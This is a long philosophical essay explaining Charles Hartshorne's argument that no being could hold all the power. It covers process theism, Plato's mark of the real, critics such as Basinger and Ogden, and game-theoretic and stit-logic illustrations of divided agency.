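# Hartshorne's argument that no being could hold all the power

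## Hartshorne and the question of perfect power

Omnipotence is the supreme power that Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally ascribed to God. The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000) argued in print for more than forty years that one common understanding of it, the monopolistic view, makes no sense. On this view, a being with perfect power holds all the power there is. Hartshorne objected that any genuine world contains other agents, and that because each of them decides something for itself, no single being can decide everything. He still believed in God, who in his account has the greatest power that any being could have, while other beings have some power too.

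Hartshorne grew up in Pennsylvania as the son of an Anglican minister. He served in France as a medic in the First World War and took a box of philosophy books to the front, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Hartshorne*. After a doctorate at Harvard and two years in Germany, he returned to Harvard in 1925, where he edited the papers of the philosopher C. S. Peirce and assisted Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician turned metaphysician. Hartshorne had most of his main ideas before he knew Whitehead's work, though readers often take him for Whitehead's disciple. He taught at Chicago, Emory and the University of Texas at Austin, and was also a recognised expert on birdsong.

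Hartshorne made his argument about power in four main texts. In *The Formally Possible Doctrines of God*, a chapter of *Man's Vision of God* (1941), he distinguished the greatest possible power from "all the power that exists united into one individual power" and suggested that such a union may be impossible. He wrote the entry "Omnipotence" for Vergilius Ferm's *An Encyclopedia of Religion* (1945). *The Divine Relativity* (1948) states the thesis most compactly: "even the greatest possible power is still one power among others" (quoted in the University of Idaho's *Three Types of Divine Power*). The last and most combative version is in *Omnipotence and Other Theological Mistakes* (1984), where omnipotence is the second of six errors he attributed to the theological tradition.

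### Classical theism and process theism

Hartshorne called the tradition he opposed classical theism. Medieval thinkers built it with the help of Greek philosophy, and Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) is its standard example. Its God is outside time and never changes. Aquinas described God as pure act, meaning that God has no unrealised potential. Creatures owe their whole existence to God, but nothing they do affects God. Alston, in *Hartshorne and Aquinas*, summarised the classical view of God's power as the power to do anything logically consistent that God wills to do. Oomen (2018), in *God's Power and Almightiness*, explains that Aquinas himself excluded self-contradictory things, such as a man who is a donkey, and attributed their impossibility to the things themselves, not to God.

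Process theism is the rival view that Whitehead, Hartshorne and their successors developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism* describes its God as eternal and unchanging in some respects, and as temporal, changeable and open to influence in others. Hartshorne, who called his version neoclassical theism, avoided contradiction by distinguishing God's existence from the particular state God is in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Hartshorne* gives the example of a woman whom God knows to be listening to a bird. If she had been asleep, God would have known that instead, so what she does affects what God knows, but not whether God exists or knows everything. Process theists also hold that every basic constituent of the world keeps some power, however slight, to determine itself, a principle they adapt from a remark of Plato's about what it is to be real.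 Process theism is a minority position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hartshorne has had limited influence on theists in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities.

### Anselm's formula

Both camps can start from Anselm of Canterbury's description of God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Anselm, an eleventh-century monk and archbishop, used it in his ontological argument, which is supposed to prove from the idea of God alone that God exists. Hartshorne spent much of his career defending a version of that proof, but his argument about power uses only the description, which an atheist can also accept.

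Under Anselm's formula, God is as powerful as any being could conceivably be. That description is empty until someone works out which powers are conceivable, because a phrase can seem to describe a maximum and describe nothing. Hartshorne gave "greatest possible number" as an example in *Six Common Mistakes about God*, the opening chapter of the 1984 book. There is no greatest whole number, because one can always add one, so failing to reach one is not a defect in anyone's arithmetic. If "the power to make everyone else's decisions" also describes nothing possible, a God without that power lacks nothing.

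Hartshorne also found the formula ambiguous. "None greater" might mean that nothing could surpass the being, including the being itself in some later or alternative state. Or it might mean that nothing *else* could surpass it, though it could surpass itself. He called the first absolute perfection and the second relative perfection, and he used "imperfection" for anything that has neither. A being may also have different grades in different respects. For example, it might be absolutely perfect in goodness and only relatively perfect in happiness. Every possible doctrine of a supreme being can therefore be classified by which of the three grades it attributes to that being. Each doctrine must include at least one grade, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations.

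In Hartshorne's classification, classical theism is the view that God is absolutely perfect in every respect. Atheism is among the views on which nothing is absolutely perfect in any respect. Hartshorne favoured a God who is absolutely perfect in some respects and relatively perfect in all the others. God's knowledge and moral goodness are absolutely perfect, because a being can know everything there is to know and respond rightly to all of it. God's enjoyment of beauty is only relatively perfect, because there can always be more beauty to enjoy.

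In 1941 Hartshorne counted power among the absolute perfections. He therefore disagreed with the tradition about what perfect power consists in, never about whether God's power is perfect. He was less consistent about this than his polemics suggest. The theologian Schubert Ogden, a former student of his, observed in a notebook entry titled *That Hartshorne is really of two minds* that some of Hartshorne's lists of God's necessary attributes include unsurpassable power and others omit it, sometimes only pages apart.

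Philosophers who do not share Hartshorne's theology have reached a similar definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* equates omnipotence with maximal power, meaning that no possible being could have more power overall. On that definition, even the most powerful being may be unable to bring about some situations, including a few that a weaker being could. Hartshorne's way of posing the question is thus fairly ordinary by present standards, and the dispute is over his answer.

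### The power to decide every detail

Hartshorne complained that theologians had "scarcely put seriously at all" the question of what the highest conceivable power is. They thought it was obviously the power to determine every detail of what happens. He contrasted this with the power to influence what happens, even greatly. Someone who determines an outcome settles it whatever others do, while someone who influences it makes it more or less likely but others still help to settle it. For example, a judge determines the length of a prison term, and a barrister who pleads for leniency influences it. Hartshorne believed that theologians had assumed, without arguing for it, that determining is the higher kind of power and that the highest power must determine everything.

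He named this assumption the tyrant ideal of power and offered parenthood as a counter-example. Good parents do not try to decide everything even for an infant, and they leave more decisions to the child as it grows. Hartshorne asked why, if we admire that use of power in people, the perfect case should be someone who rules over puppets. This argument is about which power is most admirable. It is weaker than his argument that total determination is incoherent, because a parent who *could* settle every detail and chose not to would be admirable too, perhaps more so. Hartshorne often failed to separate the two arguments, but only the argument from incoherence could show that even God could not have all the power.

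Theologians who wanted to spare God the blame for sin said that God does not cause a murder but permits it. Hartshorne replied that permission ordinarily leaves something open. A mother who lets her son play in the garden has not chosen his games, where he runs or when he falls over. She has fixed one feature of an afternoon that could still go in many ways, and her son helps settle the rest. If God decides exactly what happens, down to the movement of the murderer's hand, then God has not permitted the murder in this ordinary sense. Hartshorne thought it did not help to add, with Aquinas, that God decides that the creature shall do the act freely.

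The diagnosis is partly overstated, because Aquinas did ask what an all-powerful being can do. He concluded that God cannot draw a circle with unequal radii, undo the past or act against the divine nature, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hartshorne agreed with him on all three. But Aquinas did not treat it as a contradiction for one agent alone to bring about a situation in which several agents make decisions. Hartshorne had this omission in mind, and it is real, but it is narrower than a failure to examine the question.

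Being able to determine everything is also different from actually doing so. Hartshorne moved quickly from the first to the second, as when he wrote that on the traditional view "whatever happens is divinely made to happen". The Protestant reformer Martin Luther did hold a view that strong. In a passage quoted on the University of Idaho page, he explained that by omnipotence he meant an active power that works everything in everyone, not a power to do many things that God leaves undone, and he concluded that it abolishes free choice. Other theologians, as Hartshorne acknowledged, said that God could determine everything but chose to let human beings decide some things for themselves. An objection that refutes Luther may not refute their view.

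Hartshorne cared about the question for more than logical reasons. People who develop cancer or lose someone they love ask why God has done this to them, and he blamed theologians for teaching them to ask it. A God with all the power would be responsible for everything that happens, but if power is divided, so is responsibility. In 1941 he called this the minimal solution to the problem of evil, the problem of how a perfectly good and supremely powerful God could coexist with suffering.

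### Why this is not the stone paradox

The best-known puzzle about omnipotence is whether an omnipotent being can make a stone so heavy that it cannot lift it. Either answer implies that there is something the being cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two solutions, using an omnipotent agent named Jane. If Jane is omnipotent by her very nature, a stone she cannot move is as impossible as a square circle, so failing to make one is no weakness. If she merely happens to be omnipotent, she can bring about both situations at different times, by making a stone and moving it, then giving up her omnipotence and being unable to move it.

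Both solutions concern what Jane's own powers allow her to do to an inert object, with no other agent involved. Hartshorne's objection concerns cases with a second agent, and it would stand even if every puzzle about stones had an agreed solution. A wedding, for example, requires two people to consent. The bride can propose, persuade and book the church, but however strong she is, she cannot supply the groom's consent if it is to be his own decision. Hartshorne held that the same is true when one of the agents is God.

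His argument more closely resembles a puzzle about two omnipotent beings, one trying to move a feather while the other tries to keep it still. Neither can overcome the other, and the usual conclusion is that there cannot be two omnipotent beings. The puzzle requires two equally powerful beings, but Hartshorne's argument requires only a supreme being and a very weak agent, provided that the weak agent really decides something.

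### What it means to decide something

Whether the weak agent decides anything depends on what free choice is, and philosophers disagree about that. For example, Anna might hesitate at a café counter and then order tea instead of coffee.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at an earlier time, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possible future. If it is true, the state of the world a century before Anna's birth, combined with the laws, guaranteed that she would order tea. In a theological version, God's decision takes the place of the past and the laws. Hartshorne rejected both versions. He held that physics had replaced strict causal laws with statistical ones, although he conceded that some scientists still hoped for a deterministic theory.

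Anna has libertarian freedom (unrelated to the political doctrine) if, with the past and the laws exactly as they were, she could have ordered coffee. Her upbringing and her thirst may have narrowed the options and made tea likely, but she settled the matter herself. Hartshorne held a view of this kind. He thought that past conditions are necessary for a decision and fix a range of possibilities, and that the person deciding determines which of them becomes actual. He extended a much fainter version of the same freedom to animals, and even to atoms.

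Compatibilism is the view that Anna's choice can be free even if earlier events fully determined it. For a compatibilist, its freedom depends on how it came about. Anna considered both drinks, no one forced or tricked her, she ordered what she wanted, and she would have ordered coffee if she had wanted it. Hartshorne wrote that many philosophers accepted this position, then gave an unfriendly account of it. He said compatibilists treat deciding as a psychological process and never seriously ask what it contributes to the causal structure of the world. He thought the behaviourist B. F. Skinner was more candid, because Skinner accepted determinism and gave up on freedom.

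Hartshorne's notion of an agent depends on rejecting compatibilism. For him, an agent settles by its own decision something that was not already settled. Suppose Anna is at a counter, choosing between tea and coffee. By Hartshorne's standard, she is an agent if she has libertarian freedom, but not if determinism is true, because then her choice was settled before she reached the counter, however carefully she weighed the options. A compatibilist will reject this standard and say that Anna decided even if a sufficiently powerful being had arranged everything that led to her decision.

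## Why power cannot all belong to one being

Hartshorne scattered his case against the monopolistic view through several books. Assembled, it has five steps:

1. Perfect power is the greatest power that anyone can coherently conceive.
2. On the monopolistic view, perfect power is all the power there is, and one being has it.
3. Whatever is actual has some power of its own.
4. So if anything besides the supreme being is actual, the supreme being lacks some power.
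5. So the monopolistic view is inconsistent with there being a world.

"A world" here means anything actual besides the supreme being, so a single sparrow would count as one. The fourth step is the "one power among others" thesis of *The Divine Relativity*. Alan Gragg, in *Charles Hartshorne*, reaches the same result by asking what a being with no power would be. If God had all the power, the sparrow would have none, and Hartshorne thought that a sparrow with no power could not exist.

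Premise 1 is Anselm's formula applied to power. Hartshorne (1967) defended the formula on religious grounds in *A Natural Theology for Our Time*, arguing that if people could conceive of a being greater than God, they ought to worship that being instead, even if it did not exist.

Premise 2 only describes the view Hartshorne was attacking, although Nelson Pike (1982), in *Process Theodicy and the Concept of Power*, charged that no theologian had held it. Whether or not the view is contradictory, it is an odd account of the greatest power, because it measures power by share. Someone alone on a desert island has all the political power there, but is much less powerful than the mayor of a large city, who has only some of the political power in the city. A being that existed alone would likewise have all the power but nobody to use it on. To show that such a being was supremely powerful, a defender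 of the monopolistic view would have to measure its power by what it could create instead of by its share.

The step from premise 3 to the fourth line depends on the words "of its own". When a driver turns a steering wheel, the wheel turns the car without taking any of the steering away from the driver. A passenger who grabs the wheel does take some of it away. Hartshorne's argument works only if creatures are like the passenger. If their power only passes on what God is doing, God can have all the power even though things in the world push and pull one another.

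### Plato's mark of the real

Premise 3 comes from Plato's *Sophist* (247e). The main speaker, a visitor from Elea, proposes that a thing is real if it has any power, however slight, to act on something else or to be acted on. He offers this test to people who believe that only bodies exist, and he allows that they may all think of something better later. Whitehead was less tentative about it. He thought Plato reached the height of his genius as a metaphysician in this passage, and Hartshorne agreed, according to Daniel Dombrowski's *Prolegomena to the Concept of God When Dealing with the Question* (2025).

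Plato defined being as the power to act on other things or (*eite* in Greek) to be acted on by them. Whitehead and Hartshorne thought he should have written "and" (*kai*), so that everything real does both. Dombrowski, a philosopher at Seattle University who has defended Hartshorne's theology for decades, calls this a friendly amendment. He objects that "or" leaves room for an unmoved mover, such as Aquinas's God, that influences everything else without being influenced by anything.

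Things that can only be acted on, like wax that takes the print of any seal, matter more for the argument about power. They also count as real by Plato's mark, which requires only the power to act "or" to be acted on. In a world made entirely of such things, God could have all the power to act, and the creatures would have only the power to be shaped. If "and" replaces "or", each creature does some of the acting, so God cannot be the only one who acts.

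The change therefore needs a justification, and Plato does not supply one. Whitehead and Hartshorne based theirs on their view that the world is made of brief events, which Whitehead called actual occasions. Each event takes in the influence of earlier events, decides what to do with it, and then influences later events. This account gives a reason to accept the change, but a classical theist who rejects the account can keep Plato's original wording.

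Even the amended mark is too weak unless it also requires a thing to decide something. A billiard ball is acted on by the cue and acts on the next ball, so it meets the amended mark. But if the cue and the laws of motion fixed everything the ball would do, it has only the kind of power a steering wheel has. Hartshorne needed every actual thing to settle something for itself. A rock is a collection, so he attributed the deciding to its tiny constituents and not to the rock. The requirement doesn't cover numbers, which act on nothing, because he counted only concrete things as actual.

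The claim that everything concrete decides something is much disputed, and Hartshorne admitted that he had no experimental evidence for it. In 1967 he suggested that the living cells of a human body have some slight freedom of action, but added that he could not prove this empirically and that his reader could not disprove it.

However, Hartshorne needs much less than premise 3 to show that no being has all the power in the actual world. He needs only one agent besides God. People are the most plausible candidates, and he had an argument about them that does not depend on Plato. We say that a person "makes" a decision or an effort. Past decisions and efforts account for much of anyone's personality. If God alone created a person's whole personality, then the person made none of those decisions or efforts, and our ordinary use of "makes" is mistaken. This argument appeals to ordinary speech,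 and compatibilists also say that people make decisions. But someone who already believes in libertarian freedom does not need a theory of cells to conclude that power is divided. The full premise 3 extends the conclusion to every possible world, including one that contains only gas.

### Dombrowski's restatement and the argument from resistance

Dombrowski gives the most recent compact statement of the argument. He was answering the philosopher James Sterba, who had argued in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) that the horrors of the actual world rule out a good and all-powerful God. Dombrowski agrees that they rule out the God of classical theism, but he objects that Sterba took that God to be the only one worth discussing and dismissed the process alternative on his last page as a merely "limited" God.

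Dombrowski makes four criticisms of omnipotence. Two are about the effects of believing in it. He thinks the belief makes the problem of evil as hard as it could be and has encouraged authoritarian rulers to imitate a God whom theologians had modelled on Caesar. Someone could accept both criticisms and still believe in an omnipotent God, or at least wish for one, as he acknowledges in the case of evil. The other two criticisms are about whether the idea makes sense. He argues that if to exist is to have power, then a God with all of it "would render everything else powerless (i.e., nonexistent)". Since other things exist, there is no such God. He also argues that creation out of nothing is unintelligible.

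Dombrowski defines omnipotence as the view that God *ultimately* has all power, but his argument refutes a slightly different view, that God literally possesses all the power and leaves none to anyone else. A theologian who holds the first view could say that creatures have real power on loan from God, much as a tenant has the keys to a flat that the landlord ultimately controls. The sparrow's having some power would not contradict that view.

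Hartshorne also argues that control cannot be absolute, because it must be exercised over something. If whatever exists has some power, then the thing under control cannot be completely inert and will offer some resistance, however slight. Power that meets resistance is not absolute. Dombrowski adds that power over us would not really be power over us "if we counted for nothing". A drill sergeant, for example, has power over recruits because they understand his orders and could disobey them. A ventriloquist does not have that kind of power over his dummy, even though the dummy never disobeys.

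The comparison is good, but something can resist without helping to determine the result. Marble resists the chisel, but a skilled sculptor gives it exactly the shape she planned. A parent can carry a struggling toddler out of a shop. In both cases the stronger party meets resistance and still determines the part of the outcome they care about. To show that God could not determine everything, Dombrowski needs resistance that can change what happens, and he gets it only by assuming that creatures determine some things themselves. The companion argument makes premise 3 more vivid but doesn't independently support it.

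The argument also depends on what "power" means, as Dombrowski notes when he limits it to power in the sense of giving and receiving influence. When classical theists speak of God's power, they mean above all the power to create things from nothing. This power does not act on anything that already exists, so a sparrow could not resist being created. Dombrowski therefore also has to argue against creation out of nothing.

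### What follows if God could have been alone

The numbered argument concludes that no being has all the power if anything else exists. Other things do exist, so no being in fact has all the power. The conditional conclusion is enough to answer whether a single being could decide everything in the world as it is.

Hartshorne wanted more. He thought that no being could ever have all the power, under any circumstances. The five steps do not prove that, because they permit God to have existed alone. Most classical theists believe that God was free to create nothing. If God had created nothing, God would have had all the power there was, with no contradiction anywhere. To exclude this case, Hartshorne needed an extra premise:

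6. Necessarily, something besides the supreme being is actual.

Hartshorne accepted that God has never been without creatures of some kind, because he thought creating always starts from a world that already exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not regard any particular creature or universe as necessary to God. He compared God's situation to a mathematical set that must have members but need not have the members it has. Similarly, a parliament must have members, but any of them could lose the next election.

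Dombrowski's objection to creation out of nothing does not supply the extra premise. He argues that absolute nothingness is impossible because it is contradictory to say that there *is* absolutely nothing. If he is right, there must always have been something, but that something could have been God alone. Hartshorne needed the further claim that reality is necessarily social, so that no being could be the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this claim as the real issue behind the common complaint that the process God "needs" the world. The claim is separate from premise 3 and more ambitious, and a critic can reject it while granting everything in the numbered argument.

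### Why Hartshorne denied that he was limiting God

Hartshorne disliked the word "limited," though Sterba and other readers have concluded that he believed in a limited God. In a passage quoted on the University of Idaho page, he noted that people usually speak of *limiting* divine power to save human freedom and to avoid making God responsible for evil. He objected that speaking of limiting a concept implies that the concept would make sense without the limit. If no being could have all the power in a world of agents, then having less than all of it is not a limit on God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later remarked that the traditional concept of omnipotence was not coherent enough to be false.

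Hartshorne therefore disagrees with theologians who believe that God limited himself by giving up some power so that creatures could have it. On their view, God is like a king who grants a parliament powers that he held first. Hartshorne holds that God never had the power to make other agents' decisions, and so never gave it away.

Hartshorne's reply rests on a principle that Aquinas applied to the idea of a man who is a donkey, which is that the impossibility lies in the thing and not in God. Oomen points out that Aquinas also applied a subtler version to sin. To be able to sin is to be able to fall short, so a God who cannot sin lacks no real power. Hartshorne in effect added a being that holds all the power to Aquinas's list of impossible things. Dombrowski similarly holds that God's influence has no limits, but that there are limits to how much influence a creature can receive.

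Descartes, who thought God could have made a circle with unequal radii, would have rejected the principle, but most theists accept it. They can still doubt whether Hartshorne was entitled to use it here. We can see that a man who is a donkey is impossible without any theory, but a world in which one being has all the power is impossible only if premise 3 is true. The reply therefore works only for people whom the argument has already convinced. A theologian who thinks God lends creatures all their power will say that a God with less control than that is limited.

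Hartshorne's defenders can make the same complaint about their critics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that anyone who thinks God could bring about every consistent state of affairs already assumes that one being is enough to bring about each of them. James Keller, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people can justify belief in omnipotence only by appealing to metaphysical schemes or intuitions that are no better established than omnipotence itself. He is probably right, but the same is true of the version of Plato's mark that uses "and". Whether Hartshorne's God is limited depends on which picture of reality is correct, and calling that God "limited" does not settle which one is.

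### The social view of power

Hartshorne gave *The Divine Relativity* the subtitle *A Social Conception of God*. On this social view, the greatest possible power is the greatest possible influence on agents who partly determine themselves. Among other differences, God's influence reaches further than a human being's. God influences every creature there is, while a teacher influences her pupils and perhaps their children, but nobody who died before she was born.

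Hartshorne also thought that God influences each basic constituent of the world directly. A person who speaks to another influences them through intermediaries, by moving the air, which moves the listener's eardrums. Hartshorne modeled God's action on memory, in which the experience a person had a moment ago affects the present one with nothing in between. Whitehead called this influence persuasion. God presents each creature with an ideal of what it could become, and the creature decides how far to follow it.

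Hartshorne counted the ability to receive influence as part of perfect power. He thought that Aquinas's God, who acts on everything and undergoes nothing, had less power than the God he himself described. He wrote that speaking is a way of acting and listening a way of undergoing, and that people who try to prove their superiority by speaking without listening are poor authorities on what is valuable. A doctor who can take in what her patients tell her can do more for them than one who cannot. But being easily bullied is also a way of receiving influence, and nobody would call it a power. Hartshorne answered that there are good and bad ways of undergoing things, as there are of acting, and that God has only the good ones.

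On Hartshorne's social view, God influences what happens and also sets the laws of nature, over which creatures have no say. He wrote in 1966 that God decides "the basic outlines of creaturely actions" and guarantees the limits within which creatures are free: "That not everything can be guaranteed does not mean that nothing can be." Anna can order tea or coffee at a café, but either will go cold if she leaves it. God alone determined that the drink would cool under those conditions, while she and others help to settle the complete outcome. Barry Whitney, another writer on process theism, argues that God's power has a coercive side because creatures are not free to repeal the laws. Power can thus be divided among many agents even if one of them has sole control over some very important matters.

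David Basinger, a critic of process theism, doubted that the social view describes the greatest conceivable power. A parent can pick up an unruly child and put it to bed. Hartshorne's God has no body at any particular place in the world, and so could only persuade the child to go to bed or persuade the parent to carry it there. Basinger concluded that a God who could both persuade and use force would be more powerful. Process theists answer that only a being with a location can use the kind of force the parent uses. For God to do the same thing without such a body would take a miracle, a breach of the laws that God established.

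Hartshorne replied to Basinger in a letter of August 1988 that he doubted he had ever said miracles never happen, though he thought deceit or error a likelier explanation of the reports. Basinger wrote back that he was not "quite sure" what a miracle could be in Hartshorne's metaphysics. He had found a real gap, because the numbered argument excludes a God with all the power but does not show that the most powerful God conceivable works by persuasion and natural law. A God might leave creatures with power of their own and still step in whenever it seemed necessary. Hartshorne could exclude that God only with further principles about how God acts, such as that God's influence never passes through intermediaries.

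Whether Hartshorne's God is omnipotent depends on what the word means. His God is omnipotent if it means having the greatest power possible, but not if it means having all the power, and Hartshorne called omnipotence a mistake in the title of his 1984 book. He therefore had good reason to hesitate over the word. Ogden accused him of wavering over it, comparing two lists of God's attributes from a single essay. The first gives wisdom and goodness as examples of what God must have, on the ground that nobody could worship an ignoramus or someone malicious, and does not mention power. In the second, God surpasses all possible rivals in "knowledge, power, goodness". The omission is weak evidence of wavering, because Hartshorne introduced the first list with the words "such attributes as". Dombrowski would keep the word "omnipotent" for a God who influences everything and is influenced by everything,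 though he adds that classical theists have never meant that by it.

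## Outcomes that no single agent decides

Hartshorne also argued from the nature of decisions, without relying on Plato's mark of the real or on any claim about cells and atoms. In *Omnipotence and Other Theological Mistakes*, he imagined two agents, X and Y. X decides to do A, and Y independently decides to do B. If both succeed, the result is the combination AB. Neither agent decided on AB, because X decided only on A and Y only on B. Hartshorne concluded that God did not decide on it either, unless "decide" stands for an illusion when applied to God or to creatures.

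Suppose that Xavier and Yvonne live in different cities and each buy their mother a birthday present without telling the other. Each of them will buy either a scarf or a book, so there are four possible results:

| | Yvonne buys a scarf | Yvonne buys a book |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier buys a scarf | two scarves | a scarf from Xavier, a book from Yvonne |
| Xavier buys a book | a book from Xavier, a scarf from Yvonne | two books |

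Xavier chooses the row and Yvonne the column, but neither alone determines the cell. If their mother unwraps two scarves, each child can explain buying one, but neither chose to give her two.

Adding a more powerful agent does not change this. In *God as Composer-Director, Enjoyer, and, in a Sense, Player*, a lecture he first gave in 1987, Hartshorne (2001) added God as a third agent, Z, who decides on C. The result is then ABC, which no single agent decided on either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mutual love between God and a woman named Ruth, which needs both of them, just as a wedding does. If God is all-loving, God cannot fail to love Ruth, but whether she loves God is still up to her.

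Aquinas had a possible answer: one effect can belong wholly to each of two causes, as a flute's music belongs wholly to the instrument and wholly to the player. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the music comes wholly from the flute and the player together, which does not imply that it comes wholly from either. That is correct about flutes, but a follower of Aquinas could reply that God causes Ruth's love by causing her to love freely, not by working alongside her as a second contributor, and so settles her side as well as God's own.

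The word "independently" in Hartshorne's example excludes the possibility that God decided on the two scarves by settling both Xavier's choice and Yvonne's. Hartshorne thought that if God had done so, there would be only one decision-maker and nothing for it to make decisions about. The University of Idaho page quotes him as saying that its decisions "could refer to nothing except themselves". Someone who thinks a choice can be free even though another being settled it will not accept this. The argument therefore shows what follows if Xavier and Yvonne are agents in Hartshorne's sense, but it does not prove that they are.

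### Chance without randomness

Hartshorne concluded that any world with several agents contains chance, which he defined as what is "not decided by any agent, and not fully determined by the past". The two scarves meet this definition, although neither purchase was random, and Xavier may have thought about his for a week. Hartshorne suggested that chance is just how decisions look from the outside.

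An outcome is chance in Hartshorne's sense only if nobody decided on it and earlier conditions did not guarantee it. Xavier's purchase was not chance, because he decided on it. The pair of purchases would not be chance either if the state of the world a century ago had guaranteed both, even though nobody had decided on the pair. We might still call that pair a coincidence, so Hartshorne's use of "chance" is narrower than the everyday one.

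In Hartshorne's view, the purchases still had causes. He distinguished necessary conditions, without which an event could not happen, from sufficient conditions, which guarantee that it happens. Xavier could not have bought a scarf unless the shop was open, but its being open was not sufficient, because he could have walked past. Hartshorne accepted that every event has necessary conditions in the past and is caused in that sense, but he denied that the past contains a sufficient condition for exactly what happens.

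The difference is small for inanimate things. Past conditions are often enough to determine approximately what a falling stone will do, and Hartshorne thought this was all we need for most purposes. For a person, past conditions determine only a range of possible actions. Xavier's budget and his mother's tastes might guarantee that he will buy either a scarf or a book without determining which one he buys.

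Guaranteeing a range of outcomes is different from guaranteeing a particular outcome within it. Someone who rolls an ordinary die guarantees a number from one to six, but not a four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general rule that someone who causes "A or B or C" does not necessarily cause A, or cause B, or cause C. The person rolling the die could load it to guarantee a four, but then the result would no longer be open.

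Einstein objected to quantum mechanics by saying that he could not believe in a God who throws dice. Hartshorne replied in 1967 that "to have free creatures is, in effect, to throw dice", and saw no reason for God to be afraid of it. The comparison holds for God, who, like someone throwing dice, knows the range of results and does not select among them. It does not extend to the creatures, because people, unlike dice, usually have reasons for what they do.

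### Twenty people

With more agents, each one settles a smaller part of what happens. Twenty people who each choose between two options can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete outcomes. One person's choice rules out half of them and leaves 2¹⁹ = 524,288. Ten people acting together leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nineteen people acting together still leave two, and the twentieth person settles which one happens.

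The argument therefore works for a supreme being and one very weak agent. If the being controlled everything except a single choice between two options, it would rule out 1,048,574 of the 1,048,576 outcomes but would not determine which of the remaining two occurred.

Logicians have made this reasoning exact. "Seeing to it that" logic, or stit logic, is the study of sentences such as "Xavier sees to it that his mother gets a scarf". The logician Emiliano Lorini describes it as one of the most prominent formal accounts of agency, and credits it to Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. They picture time as a tree whose branches are possible futures. An agent's options at a given moment sort the branches into groups, and the agent can choose a group but not a single branch within it. Xavier's groups are the two rows of the table, and Yvonne's are the two columns.

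Belnap and Perloff (*In the realm of agents*) require the agents' choices to be independent, meaning that for every combination of one option per agent, there is at least one possible future in which they all choose those options. Xavier and Yvonne meet this condition because none of the four cells is empty. They would fail it if only one scarf were left, because they could not both buy it.

Hartshorne's conclusion follows from independence. Suppose that Xavier, by buying a scarf, could see to it that their mother gets two scarves. Yvonne could buy a book instead. By independence, there is a possible future in which Xavier buys a scarf and Yvonne buys a book. Their mother does not get two scarves in that future, so Xavier's choice did not guarantee that outcome. The same reasoning applies to any agent and any complete outcome, provided that someone else has at least two options.

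Belnap and Perloff add the condition that an agent cannot choose now between two futures that have not yet separated. If Yvonne will decide next week whether to visit her mother, Xavier cannot select today the future in which she visits, although he could make a visit more likely by offering to pay for her train. Under this condition, even an agent who was alone today could not determine a complete future that contained other agents' later decisions.

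A classical theist can still disagree with Hartshorne. The logic assumes independence, and the theist can accept that assumption for Xavier and Yvonne but deny that it holds between Yvonne and God. The proof shows that this is the assumption the theist has to deny. Its steps mention only options and possible futures, so Hartshorne was not relying on some peculiarity of the word "decide".

### What a player can force

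Game theorists describe the same situation with an effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes that each player or group of players can force. A group can force a set if it can make sure that the result falls somewhere in that set, whatever everyone else does. Xavier's list includes the top row of the table and the bottom row, but no single cell. Xavier and Yvonne together can force any cell.

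This way of describing power has an advantage over asking who decided the outcome, because a set of outcomes corresponds to a feature. In three of the four cells, the mother gets at least one scarf. Xavier can force that feature by buying a scarf himself, so it is on his list. He cannot force the two presents to be different, because Yvonne might buy whatever he buys.

Two groups with no members in common can never force contradictory features. Since Xavier can force there to be at least one scarf, Yvonne cannot force there to be none. Hartshorne said that nobody could have a monopoly of decision-making. If there are several agents, he was right that none of them can fix the complete outcome, but one of them could still have a monopoly over a particular feature.

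### A majority shareholder

Suppose a company has 20 shares, each with one vote. One woman owns 11 of them, and nine other people own one each. They are voting on whether to sell a warehouse. The votes could again fall in 1,048,576 ways. When the majority shareholder casts her 11 votes for the sale, 2⁹ = 512 of those ways remain possible, and the sale goes ahead in every one.

The nine others vote freely and without threats. Each vote affects the margin by which the motion passes, which can range from 11–9 to 20–0. Each voter also decides what to put on record, which may matter a great deal to someone who opposed the sale on principle. But this freedom is no use to those who only want to keep the warehouse, because the majority shareholder alone determines whether it is sold.

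She does not have all the power in the company and could not determine the complete outcome, so Hartshorne's conclusion holds. That conclusion is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the 512 open outcomes are evidence that power is divided but do not show that anyone besides her can affect the sale.

### Moving second

An agent does not need a majority to control a feature of the outcome. In a simple game, one player openly chooses 0 or 1, and then the other chooses 0 or 1. The second player wants the total to be even and can always make it so by copying the first. The first player is then free to choose between two complete outcomes, one with a total of 0 and one with a total of 2, but both have the feature that the second player wants.

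If both players chose at the same moment, neither could guarantee an even total, because no single choice works against both of the other player's options. By waiting, the second player can reply one way to a 0 and another way to a 1. This advantage comes from information and timing. It takes nothing away from the first player and does not require the second player to know beforehand what the first will freely choose.

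The game also works with twenty people. Suppose that each in turn openly chooses 0 or 1, and the last wants an even total. The first nineteen can choose in 524,288 ways, and the last person can make the total even in each case, which leaves 524,288 complete outcomes open. If one of the other participants announces "I will choose 1" before the game starts and keeps to it, that leaves the same number open. By that count the two have equal power, even though the last person settles whether the total will be even and the other participant settles only her own number. The number of outcomes an agent rules out is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent controls.

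Some theologians describe God's control in a similar way. Open theists believe that God knows everything that can be known, but that the future is not yet settled, even for God. The theologian Grössl (2025) explains in *Providence as “Responsible Risk-Taking”* that they often compare God to a chess master playing an amateur. The master is sure to win but does not know how, because that depends on moves the amateur has yet to choose. Grössl adds that if something happens in every future that is still possible, it is already true that it will happen. By this reasoning, once the majority shareholder has cast her votes, it is already true that the sale will go ahead, though there is no fact yet about the margin.

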